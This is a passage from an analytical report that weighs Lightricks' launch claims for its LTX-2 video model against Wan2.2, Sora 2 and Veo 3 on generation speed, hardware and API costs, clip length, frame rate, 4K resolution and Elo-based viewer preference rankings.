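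| Full Wan2.2 and distilled LTX-2, 121 frames each | 1,784 s | 9.8 s | 183 |
| Both distilled, 121 frames each | 89 s | 9.8 s | 9 |
| Both distilled, five seconds of video each | 46 s | 9.8 s | 5 |

Someone who switches from the standard Wan2.2 to the distilled LTX-2 gets the full 183-fold gain, but most of it comes from distillation. For someone who already runs the four-step Wan2.2, the gain would be a factor of five to nine.

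Lightricks describes the distilled LTX-2.5 as "substantially improved" and says it retains much more of the full model's visual quality, prompt adherence and motion consistency. This implies that earlier distilled versions, including LTX-2's, lost noticeable quality. The ten-second figure therefore shouldn't be combined with the full model's preference scores unless viewers have rated the distilled model separately.

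Other methods skip evaluations without retraining. In the post *Difflet* (2026), Yotta Labs, a company that rents out AI processors, describes reusing the previous step's output when the next step would give nearly the same result. This made Wan 1.77 times faster and changed the final compressed video very little. Yotta Labs gives no such figure for LTX-2.

### Upscaling and decoding

The stages outside the main diffusion run matter more as that run gets shorter. If prompt processing and decoding together add 20 seconds for each model, the ratio between their times falls only from 12 to 11 for the full models at 121 frames, but from 9 to less than 4 for the distilled models.

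For high-resolution video, refinement can take longer than generating the original clip. Lightricks' sample code for LTX-2.5 first makes a clip at 960 by 544 pixels and then refines it at twice the width and height. The second stage has four times as many tokens, and each of its steps takes about six times as much computation, by the operation count in the previous section. Three refining steps would therefore take more than twice as much computation as the eight steps before them. Applied to LTX-2's network and its H100 timing, this schedule takes about 17 seconds for five seconds of 1080p video, including 12 seconds for refinement. This estimate excludes decoding, and tiling would change it somewhat. daVinci-MagiHuman, another open model with sound, takes 38.4 seconds for a clip of the same length and resolution.

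Decoding can take a large share of the time on a consumer graphics card. One user on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, reported that LTX-2.5 took a minute and a half on an Nvidia RTX 5090 for everything before decoding, then another minute and a half to decode. This is a single report, and LTX-2 might not decode as slowly, because it lacks the new diffusion decoder, the heavier of the two that come with LTX-2.5.

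The Trainium3 test by Corvoysier, of Hugging Face, shows most clearly how much these stages can vary. It used half of a 64-core machine. According to oaoage's Japanese summary of the post, the first working version took five minutes and 20 seconds to make ten seconds of video at 960 by 544 pixels. The final version took 22 to 23 seconds at 2048 by 1024, four times as many pixels. It ran eight steps, doubled the width and height, then ran three more steps.

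Much of the improvement came from work outside the diffusion steps. During development, Corvoysier cut CPU time from about 280 seconds to 8, and video decoding from 357 seconds to 1.6. The memory needed per core fell by more than half. The final program split each layer's weights across a group of four cores and the clip's tokens across eight of these groups. Generation became 14 times faster on the same chips, not counting the higher resolution. A slow first test of a video model may therefore be a poor measure of the computing resources it requires.

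### Measured times

Lightricks advertised LTX-2's generation time before it published any step times. SiliconANGLE's *Lightricks hits the accelerator, generating video clips in just five seconds* (2025) reported the company's claim that the model could make a six-second video in as little as five seconds, which would be faster than playback.

One H100 probably couldn't do this at 720p. A six-second clip at 24 frames a second has about 145 frames. By the estimates above, each evaluation would take 1.5 seconds, so eight steps would take about 12 seconds, not counting decoding. Lightricks must have used several processors, faster ones, a lower resolution or fewer steps. The launch material in GamesBeat mentions a "multi-GPU inference stack", so the company probably split each job across several processors.

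LTX, the Lightricks business that sells access to the models, made a similar but more detailed claim about LTX-2.5. *LTX releases LTX-2.5* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that the model turned an image into a ten-second 720p clip in 6.8 seconds on two Nvidia GB200 processors, which are a generation newer than the H100. For the paid service, LTX gives a time of 23.7 seconds for ten seconds of 1080p video, which Corvoysier compared with the Trainium3 result. Segmind, which resells access to the model, reports 37.3 seconds for a 20-second 720p clip in Fast mode in its *LTX 2.5 Pro and Fast Guide*.

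The next table lists these figures with other measured times. Deng's times cover generating and decoding the clip, and were calculated by multiplying the time per step by the number of steps.

| Model | Hardware | Clip | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-14B, 50 steps | one H100 | 5 s, 720p | 1,875 s | Delavande and colleagues |
| Wan2.1-14B, 50 steps | four TPU v4 chips | 5 s, 720p | 6,150 s | Deng |
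| LTX-2.5, 30 steps | four TPU v4 chips | 5 s, 1216 × 704 | 219 s | Deng |
| Wan2.2-5B | one consumer graphics card | 5 s, 720p | under 540 s | Wan-AI |
| LTX-2, 20 steps | Amazon Trainium | 49 frames, 704 × 480 | about 27 s | Yotta Labs |
| LTX-2.5, 8 + 3 steps | half a Trainium3 machine | 10 s, 2048 × 1024 | 22–23 s | Corvoysier |
| LTX-2.5 | two GB200 | 10 s, 720p | 6.8 s | LTX |
| LTX-2.5 | LTX's paid service | 10 s, 1080p | 23.7 s | LTX |
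| LTX-2.5 Fast | hosted service | 20 s, 720p | 37.3 s | Segmind |

Deng's two timings are the best independent comparison of finished clips, because Deng ran both models on the same chips. LTX-2.5 was 28 times faster than Wan2.1, and would have been about 25 times faster if all of Wan2.1's layers had been kept on the chips. Even that ratio is above 18, although both clips last five seconds, largely because the two models used different numbers of steps.

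There is little evidence on how fast LTX-2 itself runs on consumer hardware. An unofficial site promoting LTX-2 lists a time of about 25 seconds for a four-second 720p clip on an RTX 5090. If that is right, the model makes short clips quickly on a card that a hobbyist might own. But the figure is weak evidence because the site is anonymous and the figure's source is unclear.

Yotta Labs also timed LTX-2 and Wan2.2-A14B on an H100. A step took 0.313 seconds for LTX-2 and 0.554 seconds for Wan2.2, so LTX-2 was only 1.8 times faster, which seems to contradict Lightricks. This is probably because the clips were tiny and differed in length. In its tests of complete requests, Yotta Labs used 49 frames for LTX-2 but only nine for Wan2.1, which has the same structure as the part of Wan2.2 that runs in any one step. If the step times come from clips of these lengths, LTX-2 made two seconds of video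 and Wan2.2 about half a second, so LTX-2 would be about six times faster per second of video.

That is still less than Lightricks' measurements imply, as expected from the formula for attention. The nine-frame Wan clip has fewer than 5,000 tokens, compared with 111,600 in Lightricks' test, so attention is only a small part of the computation.

The Yotta Labs tests also allow a rough estimate of the overhead, meaning the time spent outside the denoising steps. At the speed measured on a Trainium2 chip, twenty steps would take about 9 of the 27 seconds for the LTX-2 request and 11 of the 13 seconds for Wan2.1. LTX-2 has to decode audio as well as video, and extra evaluations for guidance may also account for part of the difference.

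### Waiting for Sora 2 and Veo 3

The launch claim that LTX-2 needs only "a fraction" of the closed models' computation and time is harder to test, because neither Google nor OpenAI published how much computation each clip required. Outsiders can compare only how long customers waited and what they paid.

SiliconANGLE gives Sora 2's standard processing time as one to two minutes, which is 12 to 24 times as long as the five seconds Lightricks advertised for LTX-2's fast mode. Google's developer guide gave Veo's time as 11 seconds at best and six minutes at busy times, or from about twice to more than 70 times as long as LTX-2's advertised time.

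A provider can shorten the wait for a clip without reducing the computation by splitting the work across several processors. A clip that takes 40 seconds on one processor could take a little over five seconds on eight. The total work stays the same, or grows slightly because the processors have to exchange data. Lightricks reports 6.8 seconds on two processors for LTX-2.5, which is 13.6 seconds of processor time, but nobody can make the same conversion for Sora 2 or Veo 3.

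The comparison also mixes modes. Lightricks quoted a fast mode's best-case speed ("as little as"), and SiliconANGLE compared it with Sora 2's normal processing time. Combining the speed claim with the claim about viewers' preferences would require timings and ratings for the same mode, at the same resolution and length.

### Prices

An older version of LTX's *Pricing* page lists $0.04 per second of video for LTX-2 Fast and $0.06 for LTX-2 Pro at 1080p. The page must date from between March and August 2026, because it includes LTX-2.3 but not LTX-2.5. Press reports from the October 2025 launch also give a starting price of $0.04, but for Pro, GamesBeat gives $0.08 and AI News' *Open source AI video from Lightricks offers 4K sound and faster rendering* gives $0.07.

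The table compares the LTX page's prices with the standard API prices that OpenAI and Google charged in late 2025.

| Service | Resolution | Price per second | Eight-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 Fast | 1080p | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| LTX-2 Pro | 1080p | $0.06 | $0.48 |
| Sora 2 | 720p | $0.10 | $0.80 |
| Veo 3 Fast and Veo 3.1 Fast | 720p or 1080p | $0.15 | $1.20 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 720p | $0.30 | $2.40 |
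| Veo 3 and Veo 3.1 | 720p or 1080p | $0.40 | $3.20 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1792 × 1024 | $0.50 | $4.00 |

LTX-2 was the cheapest in either mode. In ynet's *Lightricks unveils powerful AI video model challenging OpenAI and Google*, Farbman said it surpassed Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 in several respects "at just one-tenth of their cost". LTX-2 Fast did cost exactly one-tenth as much as the standard Veo 3.1, but it cost 40% as much as Sora 2 and 27% as much as Veo 3.1 Fast, which is the more natural rival for a fast mode. LTX-2 Pro cost 60% as much as Sora 2 and gave customers more than twice as many pixels.

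Lightricks' own statements also suggest that differences in price don't match differences in computation. If LTX-2 needed half as much computation as a competitor, the largest saving Lightricks promised at the October launch, and sold for a tenth of the price, computation would explain only a factor of two. The remaining factor of five would have to come from profit margins, cheaper hardware or a decision to attract customers with low prices. The launch promise and Farbman's remark may also refer to different competitors.

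### What a rented processor costs

Someone who runs an open model on rented hardware can work out the cost of the computation more directly. Yotta Labs gives an Amazon price of $5.191 an hour for an H100 in July 2026, or about 0.14 cents a second. The full LTX-2, at 146 seconds, would then cost

$$\frac{146}{3600}\times \$5.191 \approx \$0.21$$

for a five-second 720p clip, or about four cents per second of video. The table repeats the calculation for the other versions, again with five seconds of video from each and only the main network's time.

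| Model | H100 time | Cost of the clip | Cost per second of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-A14B, full | 912 s | $1.32 | $0.26 |
| LTX-2, full | 146 s | $0.21 | $0.04 |
| Wan2.2-A14B, four steps | 46 s | $0.07 | $0.013 |
| LTX-2, eight steps | 9.8 s | $0.014 | $0.003 |

These are minimum costs at that hourly price, because they leave out decoding, failed runs, loading the model and paid time when the processor is idle. A user who keeps a rented H100 busy for only ten minutes of each hour pays six times as much per clip.

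Video models with free weights can still be expensive to run. The full Wan2.2-A14B costs more than twice as much to run on this hardware as OpenAI charged for the same length of Sora 2 video. The full LTX-2 costs less than half as much as Sora 2, but about the same as Lightricks' own Fast mode, which produces 1080p. A small company that makes a few clips a day would have little financial reason to rent an H100 for LTX-2 instead of using the paid service, though it might do so for privacy or to train the model on its own footage.

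At an estimated 17 seconds per five-second 1080p clip, the distilled version's main network costs about half a cent per second of video to run, an eighth of what LTX charged for LTX-2 Fast. The Fast mode probably used a similar distilled model, given its speed. If so, most of the price covered something other than diffusion steps.

### Why price is weak evidence of computation

Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for the closed models. Google charged $0.40 for a second of Veo 3.1, enough to rent an H100 for more than four and a half minutes at Amazon's price. But Google runs its models on processors it designed and can choose any margin, so the price doesn't show how much processor time it used. OpenAI may have sold Sora 2 for less than it cost to run.

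The price of a clip is only loosely linked to the computation it takes. Google cut the price of Veo 3 from $0.75 to $0.40 a second in September 2025, but the computation per clip probably didn't fall by the same 47%. LTX used to charge $0.04 for LTX-2.3 Fast and $0.06 for LTX-2.3 Pro at 1080p. Its current price page lists them at $0.06 and $0.08, although the computation needed for Fast didn't rise by 50%.

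LTX-2 Fast cost $0.16 at 4K, four times its 1080p price for four times as many pixels. LTX-2.5 Fast costs $0.13 at 1080p and $0.30 at 4K, only 2.3 times as much. A different upscaling method may explain some of the change, but customers can't tell from the price.

The newer prices also weaken the original sales argument. At 720p, LTX-2.5 Fast costs $0.09 a second, almost what OpenAI charged for Sora 2 at the same resolution, and the Pro version costs $0.12. The weights are still available, so people who run the model themselves can keep their computing costs low even when the hosted price goes up.

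A buyer also pays for unusable clips. In the Trainium3 test, Corvoysier found that LTX-2.5 often got details wrong and that each shot needed several attempts. If a fraction $p$ of clips is usable, the average cost of a usable clip is the price per clip divided by $p$. At the launch prices, LTX-2 Fast cost less per usable clip than Sora 2 if it needed fewer than 2.5 times as many attempts, and less than Veo 3.1 if it needed fewer than ten times as many.

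## Clip length, resolution and frame rate

At launch, Lightricks compared LTX-2's maximum clip length of 20 seconds with 16 seconds for Sora 2 and 12 for Veo 3. HaCohen and colleagues also list Wan 2.5 and Ovi, at 10 seconds each. They cite no source for these lengths, and the official limits for Sora 2 and Veo 3 were different.

"Longest clip" can mean four things:

1. Single-pass length is the longest clip a model can make in one generation.
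2. The product limit is the longest clip an app or API lets a customer request. A company may set it below the single-pass length to save computation or avoid poor results.
3. Extended length is what a user can reach by repeatedly continuing an earlier clip.
4. Coherent length is how long a clip runs before faces, objects or sounds start to change in ways nobody asked for.

Outsiders know only the product limit and the extended length of a closed model. With an open model they can test all four.

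### What the rivals allowed in January 2026

| Model or service | Length in the technical report | Product limit in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 20 s | 20 s (Fast), 10 s (Pro) |
| Sora 2, API | 16 s | 12 s |
| Sora 2, app and website | 16 s | 15 s, or 25 s for Pro subscribers on the web |
| Veo 3 | 12 s | 8 s |
| Wan 2.5 | 10 s | 10 s |
| Wan 2.6 | not listed | 15 s |
| Wan2.2-A14B | not listed | 5 s |

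The July 2026 version of Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* lists Veo 3 clip lengths of 4, 6 or 8 seconds in one table and only 8 seconds in another. Google had last updated the model in July 2025, so the maximum was almost certainly also 8 seconds in January 2026. *Alibaba WAN 2.5 Model*, a September 2025 page from the reseller WaveSpeedAI, also gives Veo 3's maximum as about 8 seconds. Extension doesn't explain the 12-second figure either, because Google offers it only for Veo 3.1, where one extension turns an 8-second clip into a 15-second one.

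The Sora 2 API accepted clip lengths of 4, 8 or 12 seconds. The app first limited clips to 10 seconds, but on 16 October 2025 OpenAI raised the limit to 15 seconds for everyone and 25 for Pro subscribers on the web, according to a post reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenAI and Google Unveil Updates to Video Models Sora and Veo*. LTX-2's maximum clip length was above the limit for most Sora 2 users but below the limit for Pro subscribers.

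OpenAI did not say whether Sora 2 made its 25-second clips in one pass. It introduced them along with storyboards, a tool for planning a video frame by frame, and the website may have joined shorter pieces. The daily quotas weakly suggest a single pass. According to eWeek's *Sora 2 Update* (2025), a 15-second clip counted as two videos and a 25-second clip as four. If the website joined pieces, computation would rise roughly in proportion to length, so these clips would take 1.5 and 2.5 times as much as a 10-second clip. In a single pass, computation rises faster than length, which fits the quotas better, but OpenAI may have set them for commercial reasons.

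No Sora 2 service offered clips of exactly 16 seconds in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the API began supporting clips of up to 20 seconds on 12 March 2026, two months after Lightricks released LTX-2's weights. OpenAI's guide lists 16 and 20 seconds as the new settings. Some developers may have had to wait longer. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sora-2 API not allowing durations of 15 or 20 seconds*, one developer reported that the API rejected a 16-second extension and accepted only the old values. In May, OpenAI's API reference page, *Videos*, still listed only 4, 8 and 12 seconds for new clips.

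Once the change took effect, Sora 2 matched LTX-2's 20-second clip length, but 20 seconds of 1080p video cost $14 with Sora 2 Pro and $0.80 with LTX-2 Fast.

The technical report's errors don't consistently favour Lightricks. It lists 12 seconds for Veo 3, which implies that LTX-2's clips were 1.7 times as long, when they were 2.5 times as long. Its 16-second figure for Sora 2 was too high for the API, which allowed at most 12 seconds, but too low for Pro subscribers. The report may have listed the Sora 2 API's limit for Veo 3 by mistake. The Decoder repeated both the 12-second and 16-second figures in its launch coverage.

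The Wan comparison has other problems. HaCohen and colleagues measured speed against Wan2.2 but length against Wan 2.5. They also called Wan 2.5 open source, although Wan2.2 was the last flagship video model that Alibaba released openly. Wan 2.5 was also no longer Alibaba's newest model. AI Video Maker, a vendor's blog, cites Alibaba release notes that date Wan 2.6 to 16 December 2025. Alibaba Cloud lists clips of 5, 10 or 15 seconds for that model, and the January 2026 version of its *Wan text-to-video API reference* also gives a maximum of 15 seconds, which is still five seconds shorter than LTX-2's limit.

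### LTX-2's own limits

Lightricks' paid service offered 20-second clips with only one combination of settings. The table shows the limits listed in the May 2026 version of LTX's *Supported Models*.

| Mode | Resolution | Frames per second | Longest clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1080p | 25 | 20 s |
| Fast | 1080p | 50 | 10 s |
| Fast | 1440p or 4K | 25 or 50 | 10 s |
| Pro | 1080p, 1440p or 4K | 25 or 50 | 10 s |

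A cap on the number of frames could explain the Fast limits at 1080p, where 20 seconds at 25 frames a second and 10 seconds at 50 both come to 500 frames, but it doesn't explain the limits at 4K. There, the service would make 500 frames as 10 seconds at 50 frames a second but not as 20 seconds at 25, even though both would take about the same amount of computation. Lightricks may have found that longer clips weren't good enough at the higher settings, or wanted to keep the options simple.

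Customers couldn't combine LTX-2's longest clips with its higher-quality mode, Pro. Pro clips ran up to 10 seconds, longer than Veo 3's 8 but shorter than the 12 available through the Sora 2 API. This limit weakens the launch argument, which combined clip length with viewers' preference. HaCohen and colleagues don't report how long the clips viewers rated were, or whether they came from Fast or Pro.

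### Length on a home computer

The service's limits don't apply to people who download the weights, but their hardware may impose tighter ones. Nvidia's *Quick Start Guide For LTX-2 In ComfyUI*, written for a popular program that runs image and video models, advertises clips of up to 20 seconds. However, it recommends four-second clips at 720p for graphics cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and at 540p for cards with 8 to 16 gigabytes.

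Memory is the main obstacle to generating longer clips. Nvidia reports that a four-second 720p clip takes about 25 seconds on an RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. This supports the matching figure from the unofficial LTX-2 site cited in the previous section. An eight-second clip takes three minutes, about seven times as long, although it needs only about 2.4 times as much computation by the operation count used in the speed comparison. Most of the remaining delay comes from moving parts of the model between the card and the computer's main memory, because the eight-second job doesn't fit on the card.

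A hobbyist with one of the best consumer graphics cards could make an eight-second clip, the same length as Veo 3's, but would wait several minutes for anything much longer. Data-centre processors such as the H100 have much more memory.

The 20 seconds that Nvidia advertises is probably a recommended limit for the open weights, not a hard one. HaCohen and colleagues discuss what happens in longer sequences, so the model can evidently produce them.

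### Extending a clip

The two closed models, Sora 2 and Veo 3, could make much longer videos than LTX-2's 20 seconds if extended clips count. To extend a clip, the model takes the finished clip and a new prompt and generates what happens next.

| | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length added each time | 7 s | up to 20 s |
| Maximum number of extensions | 20 | 6 |
| Maximum total length | 148 s | 120 s |
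| Earlier video used as context | last second | whole clip |

The Veo 3.1 figures come from the July 2026 version of Google's guide. Google released Veo 3.1 in October 2025, before Lightricks published the technical report. OpenAI added extensions to the Sora 2 API after LTX-2's launch.

The consistency of an extended video depends on how much of the earlier clip the model uses. Veo 3.1 extends a clip from its last 24 frames. If a woman leaves the shot after five seconds and comes back in the extension, the model has no image of her and has to generate her face again from the prompt. The same applies to a room that the camera has turned away from. Google warns that a voice doesn't carry over well unless it can be heard in the last second, so users have to plan where each clip ends.

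When extending a video, Sora 2 used the full source clip, so it could in principle bring back a person or room from much earlier. It also needed fewer joins: a 120-second video could be made from a 20-second clip with five extensions, while a 148-second Veo video has 20 joins. If 95% of joins went unnoticed (an invented figure, for illustration), about 77% of these Sora videos would have no visible join, compared with 36% of the Veo videos. Errors can also build up because each extension starts from generated video that may already contain mistakes.

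Google allows video extensions only at 720p and only for videos made with Veo. OpenAI did not let users add a reference image or a reusable character to an extension, although these were Sora's main tools for keeping a character's appearance constant.

People who run LTX-2 themselves can extend a clip in a basic way by using its last frame as the starting image of the next. But a single frame carries no sound and doesn't show which way things are moving, so the motion may change abruptly at the join. Lightricks lists an "extend" function in the documentation for its paid service but doesn't support it for either version of LTX-2.5.

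The launch claim about length is therefore true of Veo only for clips made in one generation. A user can get a one-minute video from Veo 3.1 as a single file, but would have to join at least three clips to make one with LTX-2.

### Drift over time

HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge that LTX-2 sequences longer than about 20 seconds can suffer from "temporal drift", worse synchronisation between sound and picture, and less variety in the scene. Drift is a gradual change in things that should stay the same, such as a character's face or the colour of a wall. HaCohen and colleagues do not explain the cause, but it is likely that the training data contained few or no examples of that length.

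The advertised maximum of 20 seconds is therefore about where LTX-2's developers expect quality to start falling. They publish no measurements of how quickly it falls or how often a 20-second clip stays consistent to the end. LTX-2 is known to output clips of that length, but the estimate of how long they stay coherent rests on the developers' judgement.

Coherence also depends on what the clip shows. Nvidia found in its tests of LTX-2 that complicated movement could make a clip deteriorate after a few frames if the user gave no clear starting image or instructions. A person sitting and talking is easier to keep consistent than a group of dancers passing in front of one another. Nvidia worked with Lightricks on the release and promotes LTX-2 as a reason to buy its cards, so it had little incentive to exaggerate this weakness.

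Anyone with LTX-2's weights could run a fair test by generating clips of 5, 10 and 20 seconds from the same prompts. Testers could compare faces and objects at the start and end of each clip, measure speech timing every few seconds, and ask viewers to rate the last five seconds separately.

### Frame rate

LTX-2's paid service offered 25 or 50 frames a second. Lightricks advertised up to 50 in its October press release, while AI News reported a maximum of 48. The table compares the models as of January 2026.

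| Model or service | Resolution | Frames per second | Frames in the longest clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 1080p to 4K | 25 or 50 | 500 |
| Sora 2, API | 720p, or up to 1792 × 1024 with Pro | about 30 | about 360 |
| Veo 3 | 720p or 1080p | 24 | 192 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 480p or 720p | 16 | 81 |

OpenAI never published Sora 2's frame rate. The figure of 30 frames per second comes from outside measurements reported in invideo's *Sora 2*, and the number of frames is correct only if the API used the same rate. At that rate, a Pro subscriber's 25-second clip would have about 750 frames, more than LTX-2's longest clip.

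A higher frame rate makes movement smoother and allows slow motion. A ten-second clip at 50 frames a second can be slowed to 25 and last 20 seconds without repeating a frame. A higher frame rate may also improve the picture. Nvidia found that clips with a lot of motion kept improving up to 50 frames a second, and recommended lowering the resolution if necessary to reach that rate. For nearly still subjects, such as a close-up of a face, 15 frames a second was enough.

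LTX-2's heavy compression probably explains this. Each video token covers eight frames, or 0.32 seconds at 25 frames a second, compared with four frames, or 0.25 seconds, for Wan2.2-A14B at its normal rate. A fast-moving hand can cross much of the picture in 0.32 seconds. At 50 frames a second, an LTX-2 token covers only 0.16 seconds and has less movement to represent, which partly offsets the compression across frames. But the higher rate needs about twice as many tokens for each second of video, and it halves the maximum clip length in the paid service's Fast mode at 1080p.

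### Is the 4K "native"?

LTX-2's service sold 4K video, which Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan2.2-A14B did not offer in January 2026. Sora 2's maximum resolution was well below 4K. By July, Google also offered 4K with Veo 3.1, but only for eight-second clips.

According to the technical report, LTX-2 reaches 1080p by enlarging a half-megapixel clip and refining it in tiles. The initial clip has about a quarter as many pixels as 1080p and a sixteenth as many as 4K. This is hard to reconcile with Lightricks's description of the model's 4K as "native", or with Johnson's claim in *LTX-2 Video Models Explained* that it renders 720p, 1080p and 4K "natively from the start with no upscaling required".

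The savings are large. Suppose the first stage uses 960 by 544 pixels, as in Lightricks' sample code for LTX-2.5. By the token and operation counts used earlier, one evaluation of a 20-second clip compares as follows:

| Size | Tokens | Estimated time on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 960 × 544 | about 32,000 | 3.8 s |
| 1920 × 1088 | about 129,000 | 37 s |

LTX-2 sets the layout, the movement and the basic timing of the sound at a smaller size, then refines the clip in tiles. Each tile contains only part of the clip, in both space and time, so attention compares far fewer tokens. Running every step at full size would take almost ten times as long.

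But the first stage has to generate the whole scene with very few tokens. At 960 by 544, it divides the picture into a 30 by 17 grid. Each square covers 64 by 64 pixels of a finished 1080p frame, and would cover 128 by 128 pixels at 4K. A distant face could fit inside one square, leaving most of its features to the refinement stage. LTX-2 also refines the tiles independently, so fine detail can differ between them, and it overlaps and blends them to hide the seams.

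During refinement, LTX-2's main network generates new detail, such as skin texture, at the higher resolution, whereas a simple upscaler would only stretch the finished picture. LTX-2's 1080p is therefore "native" if the word means only that the main network finishes its work at the final size. Johnson's stronger claims of "from the start" and "no upscaling" contradict the procedure in the report.

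HaCohen and colleagues describe this procedure only for 1080p and do not explain how the service produced 4K. Generating 4K directly is possible in principle but unlikely. Ten seconds at 25 frames a second would be about 260,000 tokens, and even eight evaluations would take roughly a quarter of an hour on an H100. At the Amazon price quoted earlier, the processor time would cost between $1.20 and $1.60, leaving LTX little or no margin on the $1.60 it charged for the clip in Fast mode.

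Other descriptions also suggest that LTX-2 produces 4K video in several stages. AI News wrote in October 2025 that users who waited a little longer could "enhance their outputs to 4K resolution". Nvidia lists a separate upscaler among the files released with the weights and describes it as a way to get the best quality faster. Nvidia also found that LTX-2 usually looked best at 1080p, so the extra pixels in the 4K mode may have added little real detail.

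Johnson described LTX-2 as limited to landscape video, with vertical video "coming soon", while Sora 2 and Veo already offered both.

### The longest clips in late 2026

Lightricks has not raised its clip length limit since January. Clips can run up to 20 seconds only in LTX-2.5 Fast, at 720p or 1080p and 24 or 25 frames a second. All other settings are limited to 10 seconds. LTX-2.5 adds vertical and square formats, and it can set a clip's length based on the prompt.

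| Model | Longest clip in one generation | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wan3.0 | 30 s | no |
| LTX-2.5 Fast | 20 s | yes |
| LTX-2.5 Pro | 10 s | yes |
| Veo 3.1 | 8 s | no |

Alibaba overtook Lightricks in clip length in August. Wan3.0 makes up to 30 seconds of video in a single pass, twice the limit of Wan2.7, at up to 1080p, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Wan3.0 Generates 30-Second AI Videos From Documents* (2026). The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, which tried the model on the day its public test began, counted only two companies that offered 30 seconds in one generation (*Wan 3.0 有了自己的镜头美学*, 2026).

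The reviewer also made a music video of about 20 seconds in a single take, with several dancers crossing in front of each other, and found that their faces and clothes stayed consistent. Drift should be easiest to see in this kind of scene. But this was one reviewer's impression of a few clips, and eWeek notes that nobody had independently verified Alibaba's claims about consistency.

These newer limits don't always refer to one continuous shot. LTX-2 made a single shot, while LTX-2.5 and Wan3.0 can both cut between several shots in one generation. A cut makes part of the task easier because movement doesn't have to continue across it. The characters and setting still have to match. For videos with several shots, Alibaba Cloud's *Wan3.0 Video Generation* recommends four to six seconds per shot, so a 30-second clip would typically contain five to seven shots.

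Someone who edits together shots of that length could generate each one within Veo's eight-second limit. A longer limit matters more for unbroken takes and conversation. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a character can say about 20 words in 8 seconds and 50 in 20 seconds.

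## Quality as judged by viewers

Lightricks' third launch claim was that viewers liked LTX-2's clips about as much as those of Veo 3 and Sora 2. The usual test is a pairwise comparison, in which a viewer watches two clips that different models made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. HaCohen and colleagues offer evidence of this kind from an internal Lightricks study and a November 2025 public ranking.

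### From votes to Elo scores

A preference arena collects thousands of such votes and converts them into Elo scores, a system first used for chess players. If models A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the share of votes that A should win against B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of the votes between them, rising to about 64% with a 100-point lead and 76% with a 200-point lead.

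Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so each arena has to choose a reference point to fix its scale. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, now sets Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) at 1000, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. In the summer of 2026 its reference was Seedance 1.5 pro. A change of reference can lower a model's score even if viewers like the model as much as before.

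Chess officials update a player's Elo score after every game, by an amount that depends on settings they choose. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Elo rankings of AI models depended heavily on such settings. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by using the Bradley-Terry method, which has the same formula but no such settings. It uses all the votes at once to find the scores that make them most likely.

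The scores are estimates. If viewers compare two models in $n$ votes and like them equally, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between their scores is about $\pm 680/\sqrt{n}$ points, or ±68 points for 100 votes, ±15 for 2,000 and ±10 for 5,000. Artificial Analysis warns that its intervals may be slightly too narrow because it treats every vote as independent, even when the same person cast several.

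A model's rank doesn't show how far it is ahead of or behind the others. In June 2026, only nine points separated 8th place from 13th on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. The model in 8th should therefore win 51% of votes against the one in 13th, and a model could climb those five places through luck. But 14th and 15th place were 37 points apart, so a model could improve a lot there and climb only one place.

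### Lightricks' internal study

Participants in Lightricks' study judged clips on visual realism, sound quality and how well the sound and picture were synchronized. HaCohen and colleagues call LTX-2's scores "comparable" to those of the closed models, Sora 2 and Veo 3, but do not publish the scores.

The LTX-2 paper also omits the number of participants, who they were, the prompts, the number of clips and the win rates. It does not include whether participants knew which model had made each clip. It is also unclear which versions were compared, since OpenAI sold Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro, Google sold Veo 3 and a faster variant, and Lightricks had its own Fast and Pro modes. The paper lists only the guidance weights for LTX-2 and no settings for the other models.

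Without the number of votes, readers can't tell how close "comparable" is. It could reasonably mean that LTX-2 wins between 45% and 55% of votes against each rival, a gap of at most 35 Elo points. A study with 100 votes per rival would be too small to establish that. If LTX-2 won 42 of them, its true win rate could plausibly be 50%, a tie, or only a third. Lightricks may have run a much larger study, but nobody outside the company can check.

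### The ranking of November 2025

The public evidence is better documented. HaCohen and colleagues report that on 6 November 2025 Artificial Analysis ranked LTX-2 third for image-to-video (animating a picture) and fourth for text-to-video. They also say LTX-2 surpassed Sora 2 Pro and Wan2.2-14B.

*Artificial Analysis Ranks LTX-2 Among Top AI Video Models* (2025), a Lightricks press release from the day before, names LTX-2 Pro as the version in third place and calls the results preliminary. The text-to-video scores appear in *Small AI Team Surges Into Global Top 3 on Text-to-Video Leaderboard*, an article by the aggregator AIgazine. The last column shows the result of applying the Elo formula to those scores.

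| Model, without sound | Elo score | LTX-2 Pro's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 Turbo 1080p | 1232 | 48% |
| Veo 3 | 1228 | 48% |
| Veo 3.1 Preview | 1216 | 50% |
| LTX-2 Pro | 1216 | – |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1212 | 51% |

LTX-2 Pro had appeared in 1,944 comparisons, which implies a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. All five models were within 20 points of each other, so their order meant very little. LTX-2 Pro scored four points higher than Sora 2 Pro, which supports calling the two "comparable" but not saying that LTX-2 Pro "surpassed" Sora 2 Pro. Confirming a lead that small would take about 29,000 votes in direct comparisons of the two models.

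LTX-2's lead over Wan2.2 was more solid. After Lightricks released the weights, the text-to-video scores without sound were 1198 for LTX-2 Pro, 1195 for LTX-2 Fast and 1130 for Wan2.2-A14B, according to AIgazine's *Lightricks LTX-2 Tops Open Video Model Rankings With 1198 ELO Score*. With a 68-point lead, LTX-2 Pro should win about 60% of votes against Wan2.2.

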